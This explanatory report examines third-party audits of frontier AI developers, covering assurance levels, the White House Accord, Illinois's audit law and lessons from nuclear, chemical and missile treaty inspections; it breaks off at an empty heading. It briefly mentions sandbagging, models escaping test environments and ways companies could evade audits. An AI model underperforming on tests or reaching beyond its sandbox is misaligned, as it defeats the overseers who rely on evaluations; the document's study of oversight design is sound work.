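# Designing third-party audits of frontier AI developers: scope, cost and justification

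## What is a third-party audit of an AI developer, and who has agreed to one?

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, an outside body with access to non-public information examines the developer's claims, systems and practices. The developers discussed here build frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models and systems whose performance is at or near the best available. So far, the companies themselves have done most of the testing of these systems. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require yearly independent audits of the largest developers, as the law firm Hunton noted in *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). In September executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits each company to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

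A third-party audit may end in a clean result, meaning a report of no violation or serious failure, either because the company has no such problems or because the audit was too shallow to find them. How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on the detection probability, the chance that an audit finds a violation if there is one. That chance depends on what the auditors may see and how long they have to look. If audits become routine and most results are clean, there will be two problems: how to design audits whose clean results are informative, and how to justify their cost to people who read one uneventful report after another. People working in arms control have faced both problems for decades, so the inspection of nuclear plants and chemical factories is relevant to the inspection of AI companies.

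### Audit, evaluation, verification, inspection

People use these four words loosely, but some of the commitments described below depend on the differences between them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest attempt to define them. The proposal has more than forty authors, and its lead author works at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits.

An evaluation is a test of what one AI model can do or tends to do, though Brundage and colleagues also use the word for measurements of the organisation that runs the model. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have evaluated models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that the testers found safety problems which the developers then fixed. The voluntary reviews that President Trump ordered in June 2026 also appear to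 be evaluations of models. Semafor, in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, expected them to mirror the evaluations already under way.

Verification is narrower and means confirming that one specific claim is true. For example, a developer states how much computing power it used to train a model, and someone checks the figure. This figure matters because the Illinois law applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

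An audit may contain both, but it also covers the organisation. Auditors ask whether the company followed its own release rules, who could overrule the safety staff, how well it guards its models against theft, and what it does with systems it never sells. This wider view is meant to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call "abstraction error", which is drawing a conclusion about the whole from an examination of a part. For example, a model can pass every test in an evaluation while the company runs a different version, with fewer safeguards, for its own staff. Illinois will be the first US state to require audits of AI developers. From 2028, an outside firm will have to report each year on whether a large developer has complied with the state's safety rules.

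In arms control, an inspection is a visit to a site to compare what is there with a declaration, the inspected party's own statement of what it has and does. At an AI company, inspectors could arrive at a data centre at short notice and check the chips against the company's list. A visit that starts from the declaration will usually miss undeclared activity, which is activity the party should have declared but did not.

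The case for outside auditors rests on two weaknesses of self-assessment. Staff who work closely together can talk themselves out of their doubts. They also work under commercial pressure, because the company that employs them wants to release the model they are judging. Publishing more would help only so far, because some relevant details, such as how a model might help someone make a biological weapon, should stay confidential, and others mean little to a reader without training. These limits explain the emphasis on giving auditors access to non-public information. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers who give such access today usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they have considerable influence over when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published.

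### Four levels of assurance

An "audit" can mean three weeks of querying a model or a permanent presence inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such different audits. The feasibility estimates in the table date from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can detect | What they cannot detect | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
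| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that only skilled prompting brings out; practice that departs from the documents; undisclosed systems or training runs; any intentional concealment | Achievable now, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, given investment in protecting trade secrets and in standard methods |
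| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs; material misstatements; changes that overturn earlier findings | Deception that corrupts the monitoring equipment or involves several colluding parties; compromised hardware supply chains | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and secret systems with the safeguards removed | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in long-studied cryptography | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 with heavy investment |

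At AAL-1, the auditors mostly test the model from the outside. They send it questions through a programming interface, try several versions of it, switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and run private test suites for skills such as hacking. To assess the company, they read what it gives them, interview a few key people and accept written statements about the rest. The paper's sample conclusion is that, within a three-week evaluation, the auditors found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This finding covers only one system and one kind of harm over three weeks, and it doesn't establish that the system can't give such help. Brundage and colleagues concede that some standards in other industries would not count such an engagement as an audit.

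AAL-2 auditors still use the company's documents, but they base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's internal tests to check the results. They also look for sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability because it is being tested, which requires some access to the model's internal workings. They derive a statistical signature of the model they are auditing and compare it with the model customers are using, in case the company has submitted one model for audit and released another. They use release checklists, logs of escalated concerns and interviews across departments to learn how decisions are made in practice. A typical finding would be that the auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it had followed its release procedure for this deployment. The auditors still assume that the areas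 they sampled are typical of the rest and that nobody at the company is actively deceiving them.

The third level drops the second of those assumptions for most purposes. Everything the company does is in scope unless someone shows why it should not be, and the auditors have "white-box" access, so they can examine the models' internals directly. They stay for years, review large training runs and releases as they happen, and are paid by a source other than the company. This level relies heavily on compute accounting, which means tracking the developer's use of computing hardware to check that no large training run or deployment has been left out. If the accounts balance, auditors can state that no undisclosed training run has exceeded an agreed size, which they cannot do at lower levels. The certification weakens automatically when something material changes. Even so, the paper acknowledges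 that a very sceptical outsider, who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity, would not rely on an AAL-3 audit where the stakes are very high.

AAL-4 is the level of assurance meant for sceptics. Brundage and colleagues found no definition of "very high assurance" in the literature on auditing, so they based AAL-4 on the verification of arms-control agreements. They suggest that it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China. Several audit teams with no shared dependencies would work in parallel, with unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers who report hidden hardware. The chips would generate verifiable records of what they had computed, and technicians would take some of the chips apart to look for tampering. Auditors could then conclude that the hardware and cryptographic records confirm compliance with, for example, a restriction on fine-tuning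 models for dangerous purposes, even allowing for attempts at evasion.

The most important difference in this scale is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Up to AAL-2, a clean result covers only what the company chose to declare, and a hidden training run would not change it. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, so audits in the near future are likely to have this limitation. The table's dates for the higher levels are conditional guesses, and elsewhere the paper states that AAL-3 "appears (at least) very difficult today" and that AAL-4 appears infeasible.

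The scale ranks audits by confidence, but the descriptions of its levels give no detection probabilities, so "moderate assurance" could mean a wide range of chances of catching a given failure. Several authors also work for organisations that test models, including METR and Apollo Research, which would gain from a larger market. This is a reason to want measured results instead of labels, though not to dismiss the scheme, whose descriptions of the lower levels make clear how little they can establish.

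### The White House Accord

The broadest promise of outside scrutiny so far is political. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being his administration's new term for AI) with executives of six companies. Infosecurity Magazine, in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names them: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The operative text fills a single page and sets out four layers of "controls and audits" for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

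1. Internal controls that monitor the models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes what it finds.
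3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the other three and sees to it that the company remedies the problems.

The clause on hacking came after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed incidents in which models being tested reached beyond their test environments.

The Accord's third layer requires an outsider to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This assessment covers the organisation as well as its models. But the company decides what is intended, so an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls were working as designed. Because the Accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", a company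 could also hire a firm whose experience is mainly in testing models. Business Standard pointed out in *US AI accord* that the Accord appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method. The companies agreed instead to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves.

The Accord also has no legal force and creates no new regulatory requirements. Its text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring contrasted this with the June order on government review of models before release and saw the administration moving toward a lighter approach.

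The original text had no deadlines, but some followed on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories, with SpaceX now in xAI's place. The White House statement, quoted by Reuters in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), gives each company until 31 December 2026 to form its internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. The News International, in *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026), adds that the companies must draft cybersecurity and biosecurity roadmaps by the end of December. It calls the deadlines firm, which is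 stronger than the statement's "will aim to", and notes that the Accord leaves unclear what happens to a company that does not comply.

The auditor is due a month before the minimum standards, so a firm hired in December will start work with no agreed standards to audit against. It could help write them, but it would then be auditing a company against rules it had helped draft. The December deadline is only for hiring, and the milestones that Reuters reported include no date for a first audit, no interval between audits, no required depth and no commitment to publish the findings. A few weeks of AAL-1 testing would appear to satisfy them as well as a year of AAL-2 work.

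### What the law requires

Most legislation on frontier AI relies on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and parts of the European Union's AI Act generally have developers assess their own risks and publish or report the results, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Neither the California law nor the New York law requires a yearly outside audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Article 92 of the European act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model when the provider's documents do not settle whether it has complied, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations, which happen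 when there is cause rather than on a yearly schedule.

Illinois went further with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The audit duty falls on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The version that the state Senate passed requires each of these companies to hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with technical experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay the auditor, but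 not on terms that depend on the result.

The auditor examines whether the company complies with one section of the act. That section mainly concerns the company's "frontier AI framework", a public document in which the company describes how it defines dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model approaches them and how it protects its models from theft. The company writes the framework and sets the thresholds, and the auditor checks whether the company has carried it out. This part of the Illinois audit has the same weakness as the Accord, because a company with lax thresholds could meet them all. But the section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and requires the company to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models that it uses internally. An auditor who checks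 compliance with the whole section therefore has grounds to ask whether the company's public claims are true and to look at systems that no customer has used.

The report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and describe the methods and information behind these judgements. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. CBS News reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* that only the attorney general can enforce the act, with civil penalties of up to $3 million per violation.

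The Senate text lets a developer comply with a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the Illinois rules, but only if the federal alternative requires third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. The White House Accord would not qualify as it stands, because it requires nothing.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, but the trade group TechNet objected to the audit clause. TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee that Illinois would be asking private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety with no established national standards or certifications to guide them. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could already do the work, but this did not address TechNet's main complaint. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted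 auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. It also doesn't specify a level of assurance. Until both the standards and the level of assurance are set, two auditors could examine the same company in the same year at very different depths and each sign a report of substantial compliance.

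## How do treaty inspections work?

Arms-control treaties leave inspectors less room for judgement than the Illinois act leaves auditors. The treaties and their annexes set out what a country must declare, how many visits it must accept, how much warning it gets and what inspectors may measure. Three inspection systems have long records: the nuclear safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the industrial inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the mutual inspections under two missile treaties between Washington and Moscow, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and New START. In all three, the country makes a declaration and inspectors then check part of it. The systems differ more in how they deal with possible omissions from the declaration.

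### Nuclear safeguards

The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects the civilian nuclear industry. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Inspectors try to detect any diversion of that material before the country could make a bomb.

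Most of the work is bookkeeping. A country divides its nuclear plants into zones called material balance areas and reports to the IAEA what enters each zone, what leaves it and what it holds. About once a year the operator takes stock by measuring everything in the zone. Inspectors then compare the books with the stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

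At a reactor, where fuel comes in numbered assemblies, the amount of nuclear material unaccounted for should be zero, and inspectors can check this largely by counting. At a plant that handles powders and solutions, the amount is rarely zero, even when nobody has taken anything, because material sticks in pipes and no instrument is exact. So inspectors there also weigh containers, take radiation readings and send small samples to a laboratory to check the operator's measurements.

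The IAEA judges a discrepancy against the significant quantity, roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive device. It also sets a timeliness goal, the period within which it aims to detect the loss of that amount.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
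| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The target detection time is shortest for material that needs the least work before it can go into a weapon. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that this approach assumes the country has already built every secret facility it needs, tested the process and made the non-nuclear parts of the weapon, so only the time needed to convert the material remains. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, and the IAEA may accept longer detection times in a country where it has concluded that there is no undeclared activity.

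Accounting alone can't meet these goals at a large plant. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from spent fuel and measures it to within 1 per cent, the yearly balance is uncertain by about 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors could not tell the loss of one significant quantity from measurement error.

Seals and cameras make up for some of this. Inspectors seal a container after verifying it, and on the next visit they need only check that the seal is the one they attached and nobody has tampered with it. Cameras record places such as spent-fuel ponds between visits. Together, seals and cameras provide continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of monitoring. Without it, inspectors would have to re-establish what is present.

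Inspectors can keep their record current only while they have access. In February 2026 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that attacks on its territory had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, cites the agency's statement that it stopped all verification under Iran's safeguards agreement after 28 February, when a new round of American and Israeli strikes began. Any inspectors who return will have to establish again what nuclear material is there and where the rest went.

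Accounting, seals and cameras deal with material that a country has declared. Iraq was under regular inspection while it ran a secret weapons programme, and the programme's discovery in 1991 led governments to give the IAEA more tools for finding undeclared activity. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between verifying that a declaration is correct and verifying that it is complete, meaning that the country has left nothing out. Verifying completeness requires much wider access. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons in the 1990s, it let inspectors go "any time, anywhere", and they used this access to reconstruct the history of its weapons programme.

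Few countries would accept such terms permanently. The compromise was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which is voluntary. A country with a protocol declares much more than nuclear material, including its uranium mines, all the buildings on its nuclear sites, factories that make equipment such as centrifuge parts, and research on nuclear fuel that uses no nuclear material. It must also give inspectors access to these places, called complementary access. The usual notice is 24 hours, but inspectors already at a nuclear site can ask to see another building there at two hours' notice or less. They may look around, measure radiation and wipe surfaces with cloths, on which a laboratory can find single particles of uranium or plutonium. The host may shield commercial secrets under rules for managed access.

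Inspectors looking for undeclared activity also need to know where to look. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the IAEA depends on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, which have satellites and spies, and on its own more limited information. The older agreements allowed the agency to request a "special inspection" of a suspect site, but such a request amounts to a public accusation, and North Korea refused one in 1993. Investigating a suspect site is politically much easier under the Additional Protocol, and Baker reports that inspectors do so much more often where one applies.

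Baker found no known major failure of safeguards that included an Additional Protocol, whereas the older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. The comparison supports the 1997 change. It is weaker evidence of how often the newer system would catch a violator, because a country that escaped detection would not be counted.

The IAEA combines findings from its field verification activities with other information to reach one conclusion per country, and does not publish a verdict on each visit. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 of these activities at more than 1,300 facilities. The IAEA (2025) reported conclusions for 175 of the 190 countries where it applied safeguards. These conclusions varied in strength, so their exact wording matters.

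The IAEA's strongest conclusion about a country, known as the broader conclusion, is that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". The IAEA reached it for 75 of the 137 countries that had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, has tabulated the findings behind each conclusion. In these 75 countries, inspectors found no indication of diverted declared material or of undeclared material or activities. For another 61 countries with a protocol, the IAEA was still evaluating whether there was undeclared activity, so its conclusion covered only declared material. It drew the same narrower conclusion for 31 countries without a protocol.

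The remaining 15 countries have agreements based on an outdated text for states with little or no nuclear material. The IAEA (2025) says it can no longer draw a conclusion for any of them because the old text limits what it can verify. The five nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises volunteer facilities for inspection, and the conclusion for 2024 covered material at only ten selected facilities across all five.

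A country can also fail to receive the broader conclusion without being under suspicion. The European Union noted in June 2026 that the agency had again been unable to draw it for Ukraine, where the war has cut inspectors off from some of the material Ukraine had declared. The agency had found nothing there to suggest a weapons programme.

### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. For many years they mainly watched governments destroy their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes in total, and the United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023. Inspectors now mainly check that the chemical industry is not producing new weapons. Of the 229 inspections that OPCW (2025) reported for 2024, 200 were at industrial and similar sites.

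The convention divides chemicals into three schedules according to how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and closely related chemicals with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains mostly weapon ingredients that industry needs in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that factories produce in bulk. A large remaining category covers plants that make ordinary organic chemicals but could, with some changes, make more dangerous ones. The notice periods in the table come from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which receives the inspectors there. The intervals are the number of sites divided by the number of inspections.

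| Class of site | Example of chemical | Sites subject to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Average interval at that rate | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years | 24 hours |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, also used in inks | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, also used in plastics | 374 | 10 | 37 years | 120 hours |
| Other chemical production | Ordinary organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years | 120 hours |

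The OPCW selects Schedule 2 plants partly by assessing the risk that each one poses. It selects Schedule 3 and other chemical plants by a weighted random draw. If a site makes several classes of chemical and inspectors have already visited it for one class, it is less likely to be selected for another. The convention limits combined inspections of Schedule 3 and other chemical plants in any one country to three a year plus 5 per cent of its declared sites of these kinds, or 20 a year, whichever is lower. India, which has a large chemical industry, hosted 19 such inspections in the first 11 months of 2024, and another five at Schedule 1 and 2 sites.

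Each year governments declare what their plants made and what they expect to make. Figures for the past year are due within 90 days of its end, and forecasts for scheduled chemicals are due 60 or 90 days before the new year begins, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. When the OPCW picks a site, it notifies the government, which warns the plant and sends escorts. On arrival the inspectors hear a briefing, tour the plant and compare its equipment and records with the declaration. They also check that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. Before leaving, they write up preliminary findings on a standard form. The UK government's *OPCW Inspection Guidance* (2016) includes a copy so that British companies know in advance what the inspectors will record.

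These visits are short. The convention allows 24 hours on site at a Schedule 3 or residual plant and 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant. In 2024 the OPCW averaged about 8 inspector-days at each residual plant and 18 at each Schedule 2 plant. Inspectors may take chemical samples, but they did so in only six of the 200 inspections that year, so most results depended on what the team saw and read.

Inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", the OPCW's term for unresolved doubts about compliance, in 2024. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 inspections, more than half, the inspectors recommended that the country add information to its declarations. In three other cases, inspectors arrived at a plant and found that it was not subject to inspection because the declaration was wrong. When member countries trade large amounts of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, both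 sides are supposed to report the transfer, but 567 of the 807 transfers above the reporting threshold in 2023 showed discrepancies. The system therefore typically finds bad record-keeping. The corrections have some value because later inspections depend on the same declarations, but they provide little evidence of whether inspectors would find a deliberate violation.

The number of visits has also varied for reasons unrelated to risk. The OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections every year from 2015 to 2019. The pandemic cut the total to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021. By 2024 the total had recovered only to 200, the number budgeted for that year.

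### The unused challenge inspection

To cover sites that a government may have left out of its declaration, the convention lets a member that suspects a violation demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The accused country has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 member governments, can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

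The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land, and it must bring them to the edge of the suspect site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country. Traffic leaving the site is monitored so that nobody can remove evidence. *Deter and Downsize* (Anderson and McDonald, 2017) notes that this monitoring covers all entry points for the full duration of the inspection. The two sides then negotiate the exact perimeter and what the inspectors will see inside. The accused country can prolong these talks, but it must grant some access within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival. The inspection itself may last up to 84 hours. The inspectors report the facts to the Executive Council, which decides whether the accused country broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection.

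Nobody has ever requested a challenge inspection. The usual explanations start with the risk to the accuser, which has to name a site. If its intelligence is out of date or the target uses those four and a half days to clean up, inspectors will find nothing and the target will look innocent. Presenting a convincing case may also expose the satellite or informant behind it. The target may retaliate with a challenge of its own, and even allies may see a request as an escalation. Each year without a request also makes a first one look more drastic.

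The convention also gives governments milder options, such as asking each other for clarification. In *Compliance and Enforcement*, Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2019) found that such consultations can settle small technical matters and build agreement on the facts when there is political support for them. But they too consider consultation an underused tool of arms control.

OPCW members did not demand a challenge inspection even in Syria, where they had reason for suspicion. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared a chemical arsenal, but the declaration left many questions open. Members relied instead on special teams, one to question Syria about its declaration and others to investigate reported attacks. Under questioning, Syria amended its declaration 20 times and admitted to a production plant, four research facilities and work on six chemical warfare agents that it had not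 declared. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues that the OPCW had raised were still unresolved, and its Secretariat held that the declaration could not be considered accurate or complete.

The OPCW still trains for challenge inspections, including the negotiations over access. The threat of an inspection may deter some violations, but no government has ever requested one, so there is no record of whether they work.

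### Factory gates and missile bases

Under the US-Soviet and later US-Russian treaties, each side sends its own officials to inspect the other's weapons, rather than leaving this to an international body. The nuclear arms agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence, and the INF Treaty of 1987 was the first to include on-site inspection. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by mid-1991.

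Inspectors first checked the declared stocks at every listed site and then watched their destruction. After that, each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year to missile bases and support facilities for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. The visiting team gave 16 hours' notice before arriving in the country and named the site only after it had landed. The host then had nine hours to take the team there.

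The treaty also placed inspectors permanently at two factory gates. Up to 30 Americans lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors lived near a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned American Pershing missile. The Votkinsk plant had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the permitted SS-25, whose first stage looked much the same from outside. A visit every few months could have missed a shipment, so the Americans checked every vehicle large enough to carry such a missile as it left. They measured the cargo, used an X-ray system to look inside closed canisters, and could have a canister opened as many as eight times a year. They didn't need to see the production line, because any missile finished there had to leave through the gate, but they would have missed a missile assembled somewhere else.

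All these INF inspections ended in 2001, 13 years after the treaty took effect, as its text specified. The treaty lasted until 2019. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, relying on intelligence because inspections had ended. Mayhew and colleagues attribute the treaty's collapse partly to the two sides' failure to use its joint commission, which existed to handle such disputes, before their positions hardened.

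New START, in force from February 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It had no permanent monitoring at factories, and the Americans had left Votkinsk in 2009, when the original START treaty of 1991 expired. Under New START, each side regularly gave the other data on its weapons and notified it when they moved, and inspectors made spot checks. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* counts nine types of inspection under the original treaty and two under New START. The US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) puts each side's yearly quota at ten Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight Type Two inspections, at places with only non-deployed weapons, such as storage depots.

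A Type One inspection at a missile base went roughly as follows. The visiting team, of at most ten people, gave 32 hours' notice but named the base only after landing. The host stopped moving treaty-limited weapons at the base and brought the team there within 24 hours. Officers at the base told the inspectors how many missiles it held and how many warheads each one carried. The inspectors chose one missile, and a crew opened its front section. The host could cover the warheads to protect their design, but according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the inspectors still had to be able to count them. They compared their count with the declared figure and read the missile's unique serial number. If the host claimed that a covered object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check with a radiation detector.

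So one inspection produced an exact count for one missile. Each side could check at most ten missiles or groups of bombers this way each year, while the treaty allowed 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The inspections could still deter violations because the host did not know which missile the inspectors would choose.

The United States and Russia each used all 18 of their inspections in the first year, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. By the State Department's count they held 328 in total, about as many as full use of both quotas would produce over the nine years before the pandemic. No inspection in the published record exposed a serious violation. There were disputes, notably over whether the United States had converted some submarine launchers and bombers so that they could never carry nuclear weapons again, which Russia said it was unable to confirm. In March 2022, after Russia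 had invaded Ukraine, NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* still recorded both countries as in compliance.

The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed them. They still extended the treaty for five years in February 2021, and they went on exchanging notifications about their forces for another two years. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024), Russia blocked a return to inspections in August 2022 and postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission that November. In January 2023 the United States found Russia in non-compliance, and in February President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation.

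According to the US State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), Russia also stopped supplying the notifications and data updates that the treaty required. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, but withheld its own data and suspended Russian inspections in response. No inspections took place for almost six of the treaty's fifteen years in force, and it expired in February 2026 with no successor.

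### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who inspects | What they count or check | What triggers a visit | Notice | What a clean result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, comprehensive agreement | International staff | Declared nuclear material | Standing schedule, with some unannounced visits | 24 hours to one week for most visits | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| IAEA, with Additional Protocol | International staff | The same, plus signs of undeclared activity | The same, plus questions about a declaration or site | 24 hours, or 2 hours or less for a building on a site under inspection | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, once the agency has also evaluated undeclared activity |
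| Chemical Weapons Convention, routine | International staff | Declared production; absence of Schedule 1 chemicals | Risk assessment or weighted random selection | 24 to 120 hours | No uncertainties at the site inspected |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge | International staff | Facts relevant to one allegation | A member's demand | 12 hours | Never tested |
| INF, factory gates | The other side | Every shipment large enough to hold a banned missile | None: inspectors stayed for 13 years | None | No banned missile left through the monitored gate |
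| New START | The other side | Warheads on a chosen missile; weapons at a chosen site | The inspecting side's choice, within a yearly quota | 32 hours before arrival; site named after arrival | The count at that site matched the declaration |

The IAEA's broader conclusion is the only clean result in the table that covers a whole country, including anything the country may not have declared. The agency needs extra declarations, access and intelligence to reach that conclusion. The other clean results apply to declared items, one site or one gate.

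*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 arms agreements dating from 1817 to 2021 by the kind of oversight they contain. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent, had none. The others provided for consultation between countries, self-reporting or verification. Seventeen new agreements with independent verification appeared in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START.

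These figures come from a two-day research event and count every agreement equally, so they do not show how much of the world's weaponry is not overseen. The categories are also loose. Wan and colleagues include the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the 1970s in the era of independent inspection, although the resulting agreements provided only for monitoring by each country's own satellites and other intelligence.

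Wan and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of conditions that verification needs, including mutual trust. The history of the missile treaties doesn't fit the claim about trust well. Anderson and McDonald describe Cold War negotiators who designed verification because they knew that trust was absent. Wan and colleagues also propose that the most durable regimes arose when rivals had a great deal to lose from undetected cheating and no other way of finding out about it, which fits the history better.

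## Which parts of treaty inspection fit AI training and deployment?

An AI model is a file that a company can copy, so inspectors can't weigh or seal it as they would a drum of uranium. The chips that train and run it are easier to inspect because they are physical, expensive and made in a few factories. Most proposals for inspecting AI therefore start from the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven included on-site inspectors, seven included a registry of chip locations, and six included challenge inspections, but only three would have inspectors re-run some of the declared work. Some of the proposals share authors, so the similarities between them are weaker evidence than they would be if the eight had been designed independently.

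Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' task into four questions:

1. Did the company train and run its declared models in the way it claims?
2. Do those models, and the data and code behind them, meet the rules?
3. Did the company declare all the large jobs that ran in its known data centres?
4. Does it have other data centres, or large collections of chips, that it has not declared?

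A company that wants to cheat will do it wherever it is least likely to be caught, so the whole system is roughly as likely to detect cheating as its weakest part.

### Declarations and counting

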